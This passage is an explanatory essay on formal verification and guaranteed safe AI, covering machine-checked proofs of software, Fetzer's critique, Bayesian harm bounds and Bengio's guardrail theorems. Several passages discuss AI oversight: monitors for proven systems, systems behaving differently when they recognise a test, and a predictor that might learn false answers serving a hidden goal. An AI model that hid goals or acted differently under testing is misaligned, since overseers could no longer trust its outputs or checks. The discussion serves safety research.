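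On the table's scale, the specification is at level 3 and the verifier is at level 9. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). Reading them at one line a second without sleeping would take a person nearly six years, so only a proof checker can realistically confirm that they are valid. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction.

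The attempt to prove the theorems also showed that some of them were false. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that allowed certain inputs to overflow a region of memory. This is good evidence for the advocates' view of testing, since these libraries had already been through Google's large fuzzing project. But some of the guarantees apply only to the corrected code, and the theorems may be false for older versions of the libraries that people still use.

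Claude wrote these proofs, but they are about ordinary software libraries, not about Claude itself. The results therefore support the claim that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a good world model for an AI system that advises patients or negotiates contracts. There is no specification for a patient like the one that a processor's designers write for each instruction.

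Even for ordinary software, a guarantee about one type of processor does not automatically carry over to another, because a compiler produces different machine code for each. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported a proof covering the complete behavior of a Linux program on x86. Like Anthropic and Theorem, Leip's team proved properties of the compiled code rather than the code that programmers write. A compiler bug therefore can't invalidate the theorem, which leaves one fewer assumption to doubt.

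*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) extended this approach from crashes to secrecy. AI agents at Google DeepMind produced about 6.5 million lines of proof about the machine code of the library behind the Signal messaging app. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains.

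Chaudhuri and colleagues also counted the lines that a user has to trust. About 26,000 lines describe the processor and state the properties to prove, compared with 6.5 million lines of proof. People guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own. This division of labor makes sense because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs but cannot detect a bad specification. If one of the 26,000 lines defines secrecy incorrectly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong property.

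## The case that a proof covers the model and not the world

The 26,000 lines that a user of the Signal proofs has to trust include a description of a processor. The described processor is a mathematical object, so unlike a real one it can't overheat or have a faulty transistor. The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) based a general argument on this difference in *Program verification*. People can prove things about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a chain of physical causes, and Fetzer held that people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable and general method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof "is not even a theoretical possibility".

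### Programs on paper and programs in machines

Fetzer was attacking a claim by C. A. R. Hoare, a leading computer scientist, that "computer programming is an exact science", in which deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. Barwise quotes the claim in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Proving programs correct was by then about forty years old. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the practice to small proofs by Alan Turing and John von Neumann.

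Many specialists were furious. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), a group of ten computer scientists, accused Fetzer of attacking a "straw man", arguing that researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied in the same issue that Hoare had promised one. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless. He objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee what a machine would do.

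The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. In Bayesian terms, Fetzer showed that nobody should have a credence of 0 that an assumption about a physical machine is false, which Cromwell's rule already implies. He did not show that the credence has to be large. His critics Bevier, Smith and Young replied that a physical AND gate (a circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on) behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters.

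Barwise thought that both sides needed to distinguish the model from the machine. Mathematicians naturally treat the two as one while working on a proof, but they have to separate them again afterward. He called failing to do so the Fallacy of Identification. He still thought that applied mathematics could justify deep conviction, and that models of computers were better than most because people had built the machines and knew how they worked. This is a good answer to Fetzer about processors, but a much weaker one about an AI system whose safety depends on how strangers will react to its advice.

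Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that the argument works only against someone who would stop testing once they had a proof. The developers of the verified kernel seL4 still test code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that it does what they intended. But tests cannot replace the proof, because software fails more abruptly than most machines. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

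### When attackers test the assumptions

Cryptographers have long dealt with attackers who try to get around their proofs. Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 MIRI essay criticizing the phrase "provably secure" gives several examples besides Ron Rivest's attack on Michael Rabin's scheme. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher used error messages to break an early version of the widely used RSA encryption system. A server would decrypt whatever it received and send back an error if the result had the wrong format. An attacker who had intercepted a secret message could alter it in a chosen way, send it to the server and see whether an error came back. Each reply narrowed down what the original message could be, and after enough replies the attacker could read it.

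Attackers can also exploit the physical machine. A computer draws slightly different amounts of power for different operations and gives off radiation as it works, and statistical analysis of these signals sometimes reveals the secret key. Security proofs usually cover only the messages that go in and out, so they remain valid even when such an attack succeeds.

Many security proofs, including Rabin's, also rest on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up mathematical flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. Each company made its discovery independently of the other. The flaws "have always existed", so the affected systems were never as strong as their users assumed.

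A finding of this kind does not refute a security proof. A theorem of the form "anyone who can break this system can also solve problem P" is still true after someone finds a fast way to solve P, but it is no longer a reason to trust the system.

The companies disclosed little else. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, encryption methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. They are moving their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. They have not said which algorithms are weak, how the attacks work or exactly when they found them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies had said three days earlier that the same discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum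 Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the National Security Agency did not name the systems either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the affected systems had a security proof.

Even such a vague announcement should change credences. Suppose a company's software uses one of ten common encryption methods, and the company has a proof that the software is secure if the method is. Its engineers had a credence of 0.001 that the method was weak and 0.001 that the proof contained an error, so their credence that the software was secure was at least 0.998. If they now think that exactly one of the ten methods is weak, but have no idea which, their credence that their own method is weak rises to 0.1. The lower bound on their credence that the software is secure falls to 0.899, although the proof is as valid as before.

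The usual reason for believing that these problems were hard, which Anthropic and OpenAI also give, is that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That is Bayesian evidence, and its strength depends on how good the attackers were. Someone might start with a credence of 0.9 that a method has no serious weakness. If experts had a 0.8 chance of finding a serious weakness that existed, their failure to find one raises the credence to about 0.98. If the chance was 0.3, the credence rises only to about 0.93. For some methods, AI systems have now found weaknesses that human experts missed, which suggests that people overestimated the strength of the evidence from human attempts. The same caution applies to the post-quantum standards, because nobody has proved that the problems behind them are hard either.

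### Why MIRI still wanted proofs

After listing these failures, Muehlhauser still recommends proofs for advanced AI in his MIRI essay. "If we prove it correct, it might work", he writes, and without a proof it definitely won't. "Definitely" is too strong for an essay that argues against certainty. His main reason is that proofs are more precise than any other available method. He presents proofs as a way to complement testing and gain more confidence than would otherwise be possible.

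MIRI was also thinking of AI systems that rewrite their own code. If such a system makes a thousand changes to itself, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving its safety, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. Yudkowsky's 2005 remark about proofs of ten thousand steps concerned this problem. He hoped that an AI could prove each rewrite correct, so that the risks would not accumulate.

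These proofs would have been about the AI's internal structure rather than its behavior in the physical world, so they would have needed a much smaller world model. They would still have needed a specification of what the AI should preserve. Muehlhauser expected "friendliness" to be much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and people are bad at philosophy.

### Bodies, brains and other people's computers

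Guaranteed safe AI does aim at guarantees about the physical world. In 2024, critics predicted that it would run into five limitations, at least in the near term:

1. People will not get strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, they will get guarantees about rough approximations of that behavior over short periods.
2. They will not get strong guarantees against threats that are hard to model, which include most of the threats that matter most.
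3. They will not have the detailed measurements from which such proofs would have to start.
4. AI will give major help with all this only once it is superintelligent, if it ever does, and that will be too late.
5. Anyone who relies on a proof about a physical machine will also have to inspect the machine intensively and continuously.

The critics' main example was a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body would be just as hard. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take over a billion terabytes.

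Defenders reply that a loose but true model is enough, such as the earlier one of whether a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. They are right that a proof does not need a simulated body, but a model of viral entry does not cover every danger, because someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into cells. A general claim that the synthesizer is safe would need a model of each such route, including any that biologists have not discovered.

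Software has the same problem. To prove that a program withstands attack, engineers need a model of the program and of what can reach it. Proving that the program will never damage anything else is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a distant database server, and to rule this out the model would have to include that server's code, including its bugs. Some defenders of such proofs accept that conversation is also too open-ended to specify, and they recommend their methods for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

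The fourth prediction already looks partly too pessimistic. The critics expected AI to help prove theorems but doubted that it would help with models and specifications. By late 2026, AI agents were writing specifications for processors and messaging software under human guidance, though nobody has yet done anything similar for the human body.

The fifth limitation is that the physical machine may not match the one in the proof. A factory may have made it badly, or someone may have altered it. Defenders suggest using cryptographic signatures to tie a proof to a particular device, along with hardware that reveals tampering. These would help, but the signatures would themselves depend on assumptions that certain computational problems are hard to solve.

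### How much of the risk a theorem covers

A good proof can leave most of a risk in place. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the parachute, the Martian weather or the transistors in the computer.

About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of that risk. At those rates, 50 out of 100 missions fail, 10 of them because of software. With perfect software, the other 40 would still have failed, for a failure rate of 40%. The rate would actually be slightly higher, because some missions saved from a software fault would have failed later for another reason. Of the 90 missions without a software failure, 40 failed, or about 44%. If the 10 rescued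 missions had failed at the same rate, the overall failure rate would also have been about 44%.

Still, saving six to ten missions in a hundred would justify a lot of work on proofs. The benefit of a proof depends on how much of the total risk it covers. For a library that reads image files, nearly all the risk of a crash comes from the code, so a proof about the code can remove most of it. For a chatbot that might talk someone into a bad decision, very little of the risk comes from ordinary programming errors, so a proof that the software never crashes would leave that danger almost unchanged.

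### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem of safety, because a developer who offers a proof relative to that model still has to convince people that it matches the world. He would rather the developer spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification as one method among several.

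He also warns against convenient models of the AI itself. Verifying a neural network is easier if its numbers are treated as real numbers, but computers round them. In the usual 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1, because the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16. Rounding is an effective objection to proofs about a network's weights, but it matters less for guaranteed safe AI, where the verifier checks the network's proposed actions.

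The usual reply is that every method relies on assumptions, and in a world model they are at least written down. This reply is strongest when the alternative is testing. Someone who trusts a system because it passed 10,000 tests assumes that future users will resemble the testers and that the system does not behave differently when it recognizes a test. These assumptions are just as fallible as a world model, and often nobody has stated them.

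Moving a difficulty can also be progress when the new question is easier than the old one. In the battery example, the verifier replaces a question about an unreadable neural network with one about how fast a battery warms up, which an engineer can answer with a thermometer and a stopwatch. But a model of how a lonely teenager will respond to a chatbot would be harder to check than the chatbot's transcripts, and in that case Hatfield-Dodds's advice to study the threats directly seems right.

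### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why people should rarely take at face value the extremely small probabilities of harm that some guarantees give. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if its argument is sound. The overall probability also includes the risk from a possible flaw in the argument, as in the earlier example of the physicists and their new machine.

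Ord and colleagues suppose that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe if it is. Then:

0.999 × 10^−9 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possible flaw, so if the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument was wrong, rather than that it was right and the unlikely event happened anyway.

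The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more everyday version in a 2010 essay about confidence inside and outside an argument. In his example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less confident, because people who build such models make serious mistakes more often than once in a billion attempts. If one model in a hundred is worthless, and in those cases the incumbent has an even chance of winning, the chance that the incumbent loses is about one in 200, almost all of it from the possibility that the model is worthless.

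Allowing for mistakes in the argument almost always raises a risk estimate of one in a billion. A flawed argument might have overstated the risk, but the true risk could be only slightly lower than the estimate, while it could be much higher. Ord and colleagues also consider that their own argument might be wrong. If there were a 90% chance of that, and the report's figure were then correct, the combined estimate would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

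"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, since physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was an error of modeling. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

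Calculation errors are the most common kind, and formal proof is very good at removing them. Studies of hospitals suggest that 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them, and Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk assessments. At that rate, an argument with 30 such calculations has about a 3% chance of containing a mistake. A proof checker could reduce this almost to zero. But if the designers of Castle Bravo had formally proved that their predicted yield followed from their model, the checker would have accepted the proof and the bomb would still have produced 15 megatons.

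This affects how developers of guaranteed safe AI should divide their effort. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the battery's world model is wrong in some important way, and one chance in ten of a fire if it is. That adds one in 10,000 to the risk of fire. If the verifier's bound is one in 100,000, the total is at most about 1.1 in 10,000. Improving the bound to one in a billion lowers the total only to about 1.0 in 10,000. The engineers would do far better to spend the time checking the model.

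A separate argument for the same conclusion can also increase confidence. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two verifiers that use the same world model are not independent, because an error in the model would affect both. A proof based on how the battery heats up and an argument from years of experience with similar batteries would be closer to independent.

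Tegmark, who later argued for provably safe AI, once found a flaw of this sort. Physicists had argued that a collider in New York State was safe because natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. Their calculation, which had about 30 steps, put the risk of one type of disaster below two in a billion per year. In 2005 Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They repaired the argument, and the estimated risk went down. By then the collider had been running for five years, and the flawed argument had been used to justify running it.

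### Monitoring a system that has a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system even after proving it safe. One skeptic finds this inconsistent, since monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee. Whether this criticism is fair depends on the credence that one of the proof's assumptions is false, and the threshold can be calculated.

Suppose the engineers have a credence of 0.01 that some assumption about the battery will fail this year. If an assumption fails, there is a 50% chance of a fire that costs $10 million. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 million = $50,000. A monitor that catches 80% of such failures in time would reduce the expected loss by $40,000.

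The monitor costs $13,000 a year to run. In a year when nothing is wrong, it has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, and any alarm leads to a shutdown costing $250,000. The probability of an alarm is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.028, so shutdowns cost about $7,000 a year on average. The monitor therefore saves $40,000 for about $20,000. The same calculation for other credences gives these yearly figures:

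| Credence that an assumption fails | Fire losses avoided | Cost of monitor and shutdowns | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $18,000 | −$18,000 |
| 0.1% | $4,000 | $18,000 | −$14,000 |
| 0.5% | $20,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $200,000 | $28,000 | $172,000 |

The skeptic is right that monitoring isn't worthwhile for someone who puts the chance that the proof's assumptions fail well below 0.5%. At 1%, monitoring is clearly worthwhile, and a person who is 99% confident in the assumptions can still take the proof seriously. If an accident were more expensive, the monitor would pay for itself at a much lower credence.

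If the engineers start with a credence of 0.01 that an assumption has failed, an alarm raises it to about 0.29 (from odds of 1:99 to 40:99), so the alarm is probably false. They should still shut the battery down, because carrying on would save $250,000 but carry an expected loss of more than $1.4 million.

These figures hold only if the monitor can detect the failure. If it reads the same thermometer as the controller, it will miss faults in that thermometer. If half of the likely failures are thermometer faults, the monitor would catch only 40% of failures and save $20,000, barely more than it costs. A second thermometer would probably be a better investment than a more sophisticated monitor.

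People who have a proof may also give up protection they still need. In the 1970s the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling unexpected errors, because they expected programmers to verify every program. Critics compared this to the Titanic. The battery engineers could make the same mistake. Suppose that before they have a proof, their credence in a failure is 5%, and with a monitor that catches 80% of failures the expected loss from fires is $50,000 a year. If the proof lowers that credence to 1% and they remove the monitor, the expected loss is still $50,000 a year.

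## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

The battery engineers proved a result about one world model and then had to allow separately for the chance that the model was wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using a range of weighted models, which includes that doubt in the calculation and so gives a bound on the probability of harm directly. In a 2024 blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio asks whether powerful AI systems could be "provably unlikely to take a harmful action".

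In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out the mathematics of a guardrail, a check that runs before each action and rejects the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail is the verifier in the guaranteed safe AI scheme, and a weighted set of models, called theories, replaces the single world model. The theories can also differ on what counts as harm, so the posterior over them covers ambiguity in a safety rule.

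### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people who each have a theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the data equally well and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging the estimates works if the member with the right theory agrees with the majority, but it can badly understate the risk if that member is in the minority. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the one based on the right theory.

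Real theories don't all fit the data equally well, so the guardrail also has to account for how plausible each one is. Suppose an AI proposes to charge the battery faster, and the engineers will accept a fire risk of at most 0.01.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of fire | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A pump is worn | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| A cell is defective | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

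The products add up to 0.0087, the ordinary Bayesian estimate of the risk. A guardrail that used this estimate would accept the action, while one that used the highest probability in the table would reject it. But if the second guardrail considered every theory, however far-fetched, it would reject nearly every action. The theorems determine how improbable a theory must be before the guardrail can ignore it.

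### Data from a fixed source

The easier case is one where observations arrive independently from a source that never changes, like tosses of a single coin. If the true theory is on the list and has a prior above 0, its posterior then tends to 1 with probability 1. Statisticians call this posterior consistency. (The version that Bengio and colleagues use also requires that no two theories are equivalent and that one could number the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on.)

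The result holds because each observation, on average, raises the log odds of the true theory against any rival, though the increase can be small. If a pump fails on one day in ten, and the rate under a rival theory is one day in five, each day adds an average of about 0.16 decibels. Starting from even odds, it would take about four months to reach 100 to 1.

Proposition 3.3 uses this to bound the risk. Write τ* for the true theory, D for the data so far, and x for the proposed action and its circumstances. The guardrail picks the theory τ′ with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, which in the table is the defective cell. Then there is some number N such that, after N or more observations,

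P(harm given x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm given x, τ′, D).

From some point on, a theory τ′ chosen for having both a high posterior and a high probability of harm never understates the true risk. Suppose the true theory already has the highest posterior. If it also gave a higher probability of harm than τ′, the product of its posterior and its probability of harm would be higher too, and the guardrail would have picked it instead.

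Nobody can tell when N observations have gone by, so this guarantee has the same defect as the other asymptotic guarantees. An AI that acts also doesn't learn from a fixed source, because what it observes depends on its own choices, which change as it learns.

### Why the truth stays plausible

Without a fixed source, the posterior of the true theory may never get close to 1. But it is unlikely to fall very far. Proposition 4.2 states that for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

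P(τ* given D) ≥ δ × P(τ*) at every step, however long the run.

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory never drops below a twentieth of its prior probability.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior, 1/P(τ* given D), which rises when the true theory looks less plausible. Suppose a pump passes its daily check with probability 0.8 under the true theory and 0.2 under the only rival, and both theories have a prior of 0.5. The inverse starts at 2. A pass raises the true theory's posterior to 0.8, so the inverse falls to 1.25. A failure lowers the posterior to 0.2, so the inverse rises to 5. Since the pump passes with probability 0.8, the average inverse after one check is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, the same as its starting value.

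The inverse of the true theory's posterior probability never grows in expectation. Each observation multiplies this inverse by the probability that all the theories together gave the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave it. To find the average of this factor, we weight each possible observation by its true probability, which cancels the denominator. This leaves the combined probabilities of the possible observations, which add up to at most 1.

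Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to make money on. If the stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and selling at that price, so the chance must be at most 5%. The inverse posterior reaches 20 times its starting value when the posterior falls to a twentieth of the prior, so the chance of that ever happening is also at most 5%. The general rule is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

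### The price of the guarantee

The guardrail for this harder case ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the battery example, α = 0.05 keeps the worn pump (0.09 out of 0.99) but drops the defective cell (0.01 out of 1), while α = 0.005 keeps all three theories. The guardrail rejects an action if any remaining theory gives too high a probability of harm.

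According to Proposition 4.5, if α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

P(harm given x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm given x, τ, D) among the theories kept.

This follows from Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory stays above α, so the true theory is among those the guardrail keeps, which are all the theories with a posterior above α. The highest probability of harm under any of these theories is then at least as high as the probability under the true theory.

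The allowance of δ covers the whole run, so it doesn't grow with the number of steps, unlike the chance of a modeling error under the earlier formula, (1 − *e*)^*n*. But the risks accepted with each action still accumulate. If every action had a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm within 25 actions would be about 93%.

The condition on α makes the guardrail cautious. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory with a posterior of one in 20,000 can then be enough to block an action. The guardrail includes all the theories at the beginning and excludes one only after the evidence has cut its probability to about a twentieth of its initial value.

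α generally has to be smaller when the list contains more theories. Suppose the list contains every possible computer program, and the prior halves with each extra bit of length. A true theory 1,000 bits long, about the length of 125 typed characters, would have a prior of around 10^−301, and α would have to be smaller still. The engineers also need a lower limit on the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory that is. They can calculate this limit if all the theories have equal priors, but otherwise they have to guess how complicated the true theory might be.

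### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a small simulated problem with ten levers, called arms. Each arm has a known pattern of ten binary digits, and the simulation has a hidden pattern of the same length. Pulling an arm gives a reward equal to the number of positions where both patterns have a 1, plus random noise that averages zero. There are only 1,024 possible hidden patterns, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

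If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about equal to the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so pulling an arm that good causes an explosion about half the time. This puts reward and safety in conflict. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails and several limits on the acceptable risk:

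| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true theory, which no real guardrail could know | Almost no explosions at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Averages over the posterior | No explosions at strict limits, frequent ones at looser limits, and usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejects almost everything |
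| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Rarely rejects an action; more reward up to a point, but frequent explosions |
| Proposition 3.3 | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α, though its assumption of a fixed source is false here |

For a given α, the theorem guarantees that the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk with probability 1 − 1,024α. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only at cautious settings, where α is below about 0.001. In a separate set of runs without any guardrail, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But when α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true risk of 0.5. Its good overall record concealed this because it overestimated the risk of safer actions.

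The simulation draws the hidden pattern from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the averages are correct over many episodes. The experiment did not test how the guardrails compare when the prior is misleading, so the results don't show that averaging is good enough in that case. Proposition 4.5 has the advantage of holding for each possible truth separately, including one that the prior makes very unlikely.

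One way to reduce excessive caution is to ask for help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when Bayesian uncertainty makes its own plans look risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks toward zero. It also proves that the agent, when pursuing its own plans, does not trigger any given event with a simple description until a mentor has done so. The agent uses a universal prior, and a version that a computer could run is still future work.

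### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All these guardrails require a trustworthy posterior. In practice, developers would have to train a neural network to estimate it, and the network might learn to give false answers that served some hidden goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the right kind of training would make this very unlikely. Their predictor estimates the probability of statements, and its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X" so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer.

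The training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that it doesn't favor a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Developers may penalize a predictor for a poor forecast of a stock price, but they may not select it because its forecasts moved the price in a direction they liked. Formally, swapping possible futures that are indistinguishable under the prior must not change how training treats the correspondingly swapped predictors.

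Bengio and colleagues illustrate this kind of symmetry with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The number is more likely to rise if the predictor forecasts a rise. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically cannot steer the number toward +10 from both above and below, because it would also have to steer it toward −10 in the same way. The symmetry does not prevent the predictor from steering the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

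Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount even with the guardrail in place. It groups possible predictors into bands with similar training losses, so that each is compared only with others that fit the target about equally well. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then, at every stage of training:

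probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band (the fraction R), and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand (the factor C), then the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. The proof averages over the bands and requires only that C is finite and that training never reaches predictors that had no chance of occurring at the start. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect C to be small, and a separate argument is meant to show that R is small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed in practice.

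Their argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could cause severe mental harm to 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical moments with each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not assume independence, but the size of the number depends entirely on independence. If one predictor in a million had a fault that made it read every sign of distress as a joke, at least one in a million would make all the mistakes, however many there were.

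Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic error should conflict with other things the predictor has learned, and so raise its training loss. That is plausible for a crude error like this one, but it needs testing. They propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. The search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many such predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

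### Safe according to the posterior

The theorem defines "dangerous" by the Bayesian posterior, not by what happens in the real world. Suppose a new coolant makes battery fires much more likely, but nothing in the data suggests this. An ideal predictor would give a low probability of fire, the guardrail would release its advice, and the battery might burn. By the theorem's definition, the predictor would still be safe, because the posterior probability of fire was low.

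The posterior serves as the target because it is fixed once developers have chosen the data and the prior. Matching it is then a problem of computation, and more computing power should bring the predictor closer. But computing power cannot supply a fact about the coolant that is missing from the data. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards.

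Even an ideal posterior might fail to keep a system safe if the guardrail checks answers one at a time. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 1%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise by a factor of about 21,000, from one in a million to about 2%. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the whole series of answers an ideal predictor would release stays within the agreed limit.

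Bengio's nonprofit LawZero acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument is "not an absolute guarantee". The argument covers the risk that a predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act.

### Separating the probabilities

A statement such as "the risk is below 0.001 with 95% confidence" combines several kinds of probability, and each has a different source.

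| Probability | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harm according to one theory | 0.02 if a pump is worn | The theory |
| Credence in the theories | 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 | The prior and the data |
| Chance that the bound ever fails, if the assumptions are true | At most 0.05 | The theorem |
| Credence that an assumption is false | 0.10 | The assessor's judgment |

Suppose the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 accepts only actions for which no remaining theory gives a risk above 0.001. Before a run of 25 actions, an assessor can add up the ways in which harm could occur:

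credence in harm ≤ 0.10 + 0.05 + 25 × 0.001 = 0.175

The credences in the individual theories don't appear in the sum, but they determine which theories the guardrail keeps. Lowering the limit from 0.001 to one in a million reduces the total only to 0.15. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the total to 0.126, but α must then be 50 times smaller, so the guardrail will reject more actions. The largest term is the assessor's doubt about the assumptions, which the theorem cannot reduce. If a neural network estimates the posterior, this term must also include the chance that training produced a dangerous network.

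The probability 1 − δ, like the 95% of a confidence interval, describes how a procedure performs over many possible runs. It is a reasonable credence before the run starts, but may not be after someone has seen the data.

### If the true theory is missing

Both guardrail theorems require the true theory to have a prior above 0. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the 2024 paper, calls the theorems genuine but objects that they guarantee nothing if this condition fails. It also argues that checking the condition would mean checking that the AI has an adequate model of the world, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

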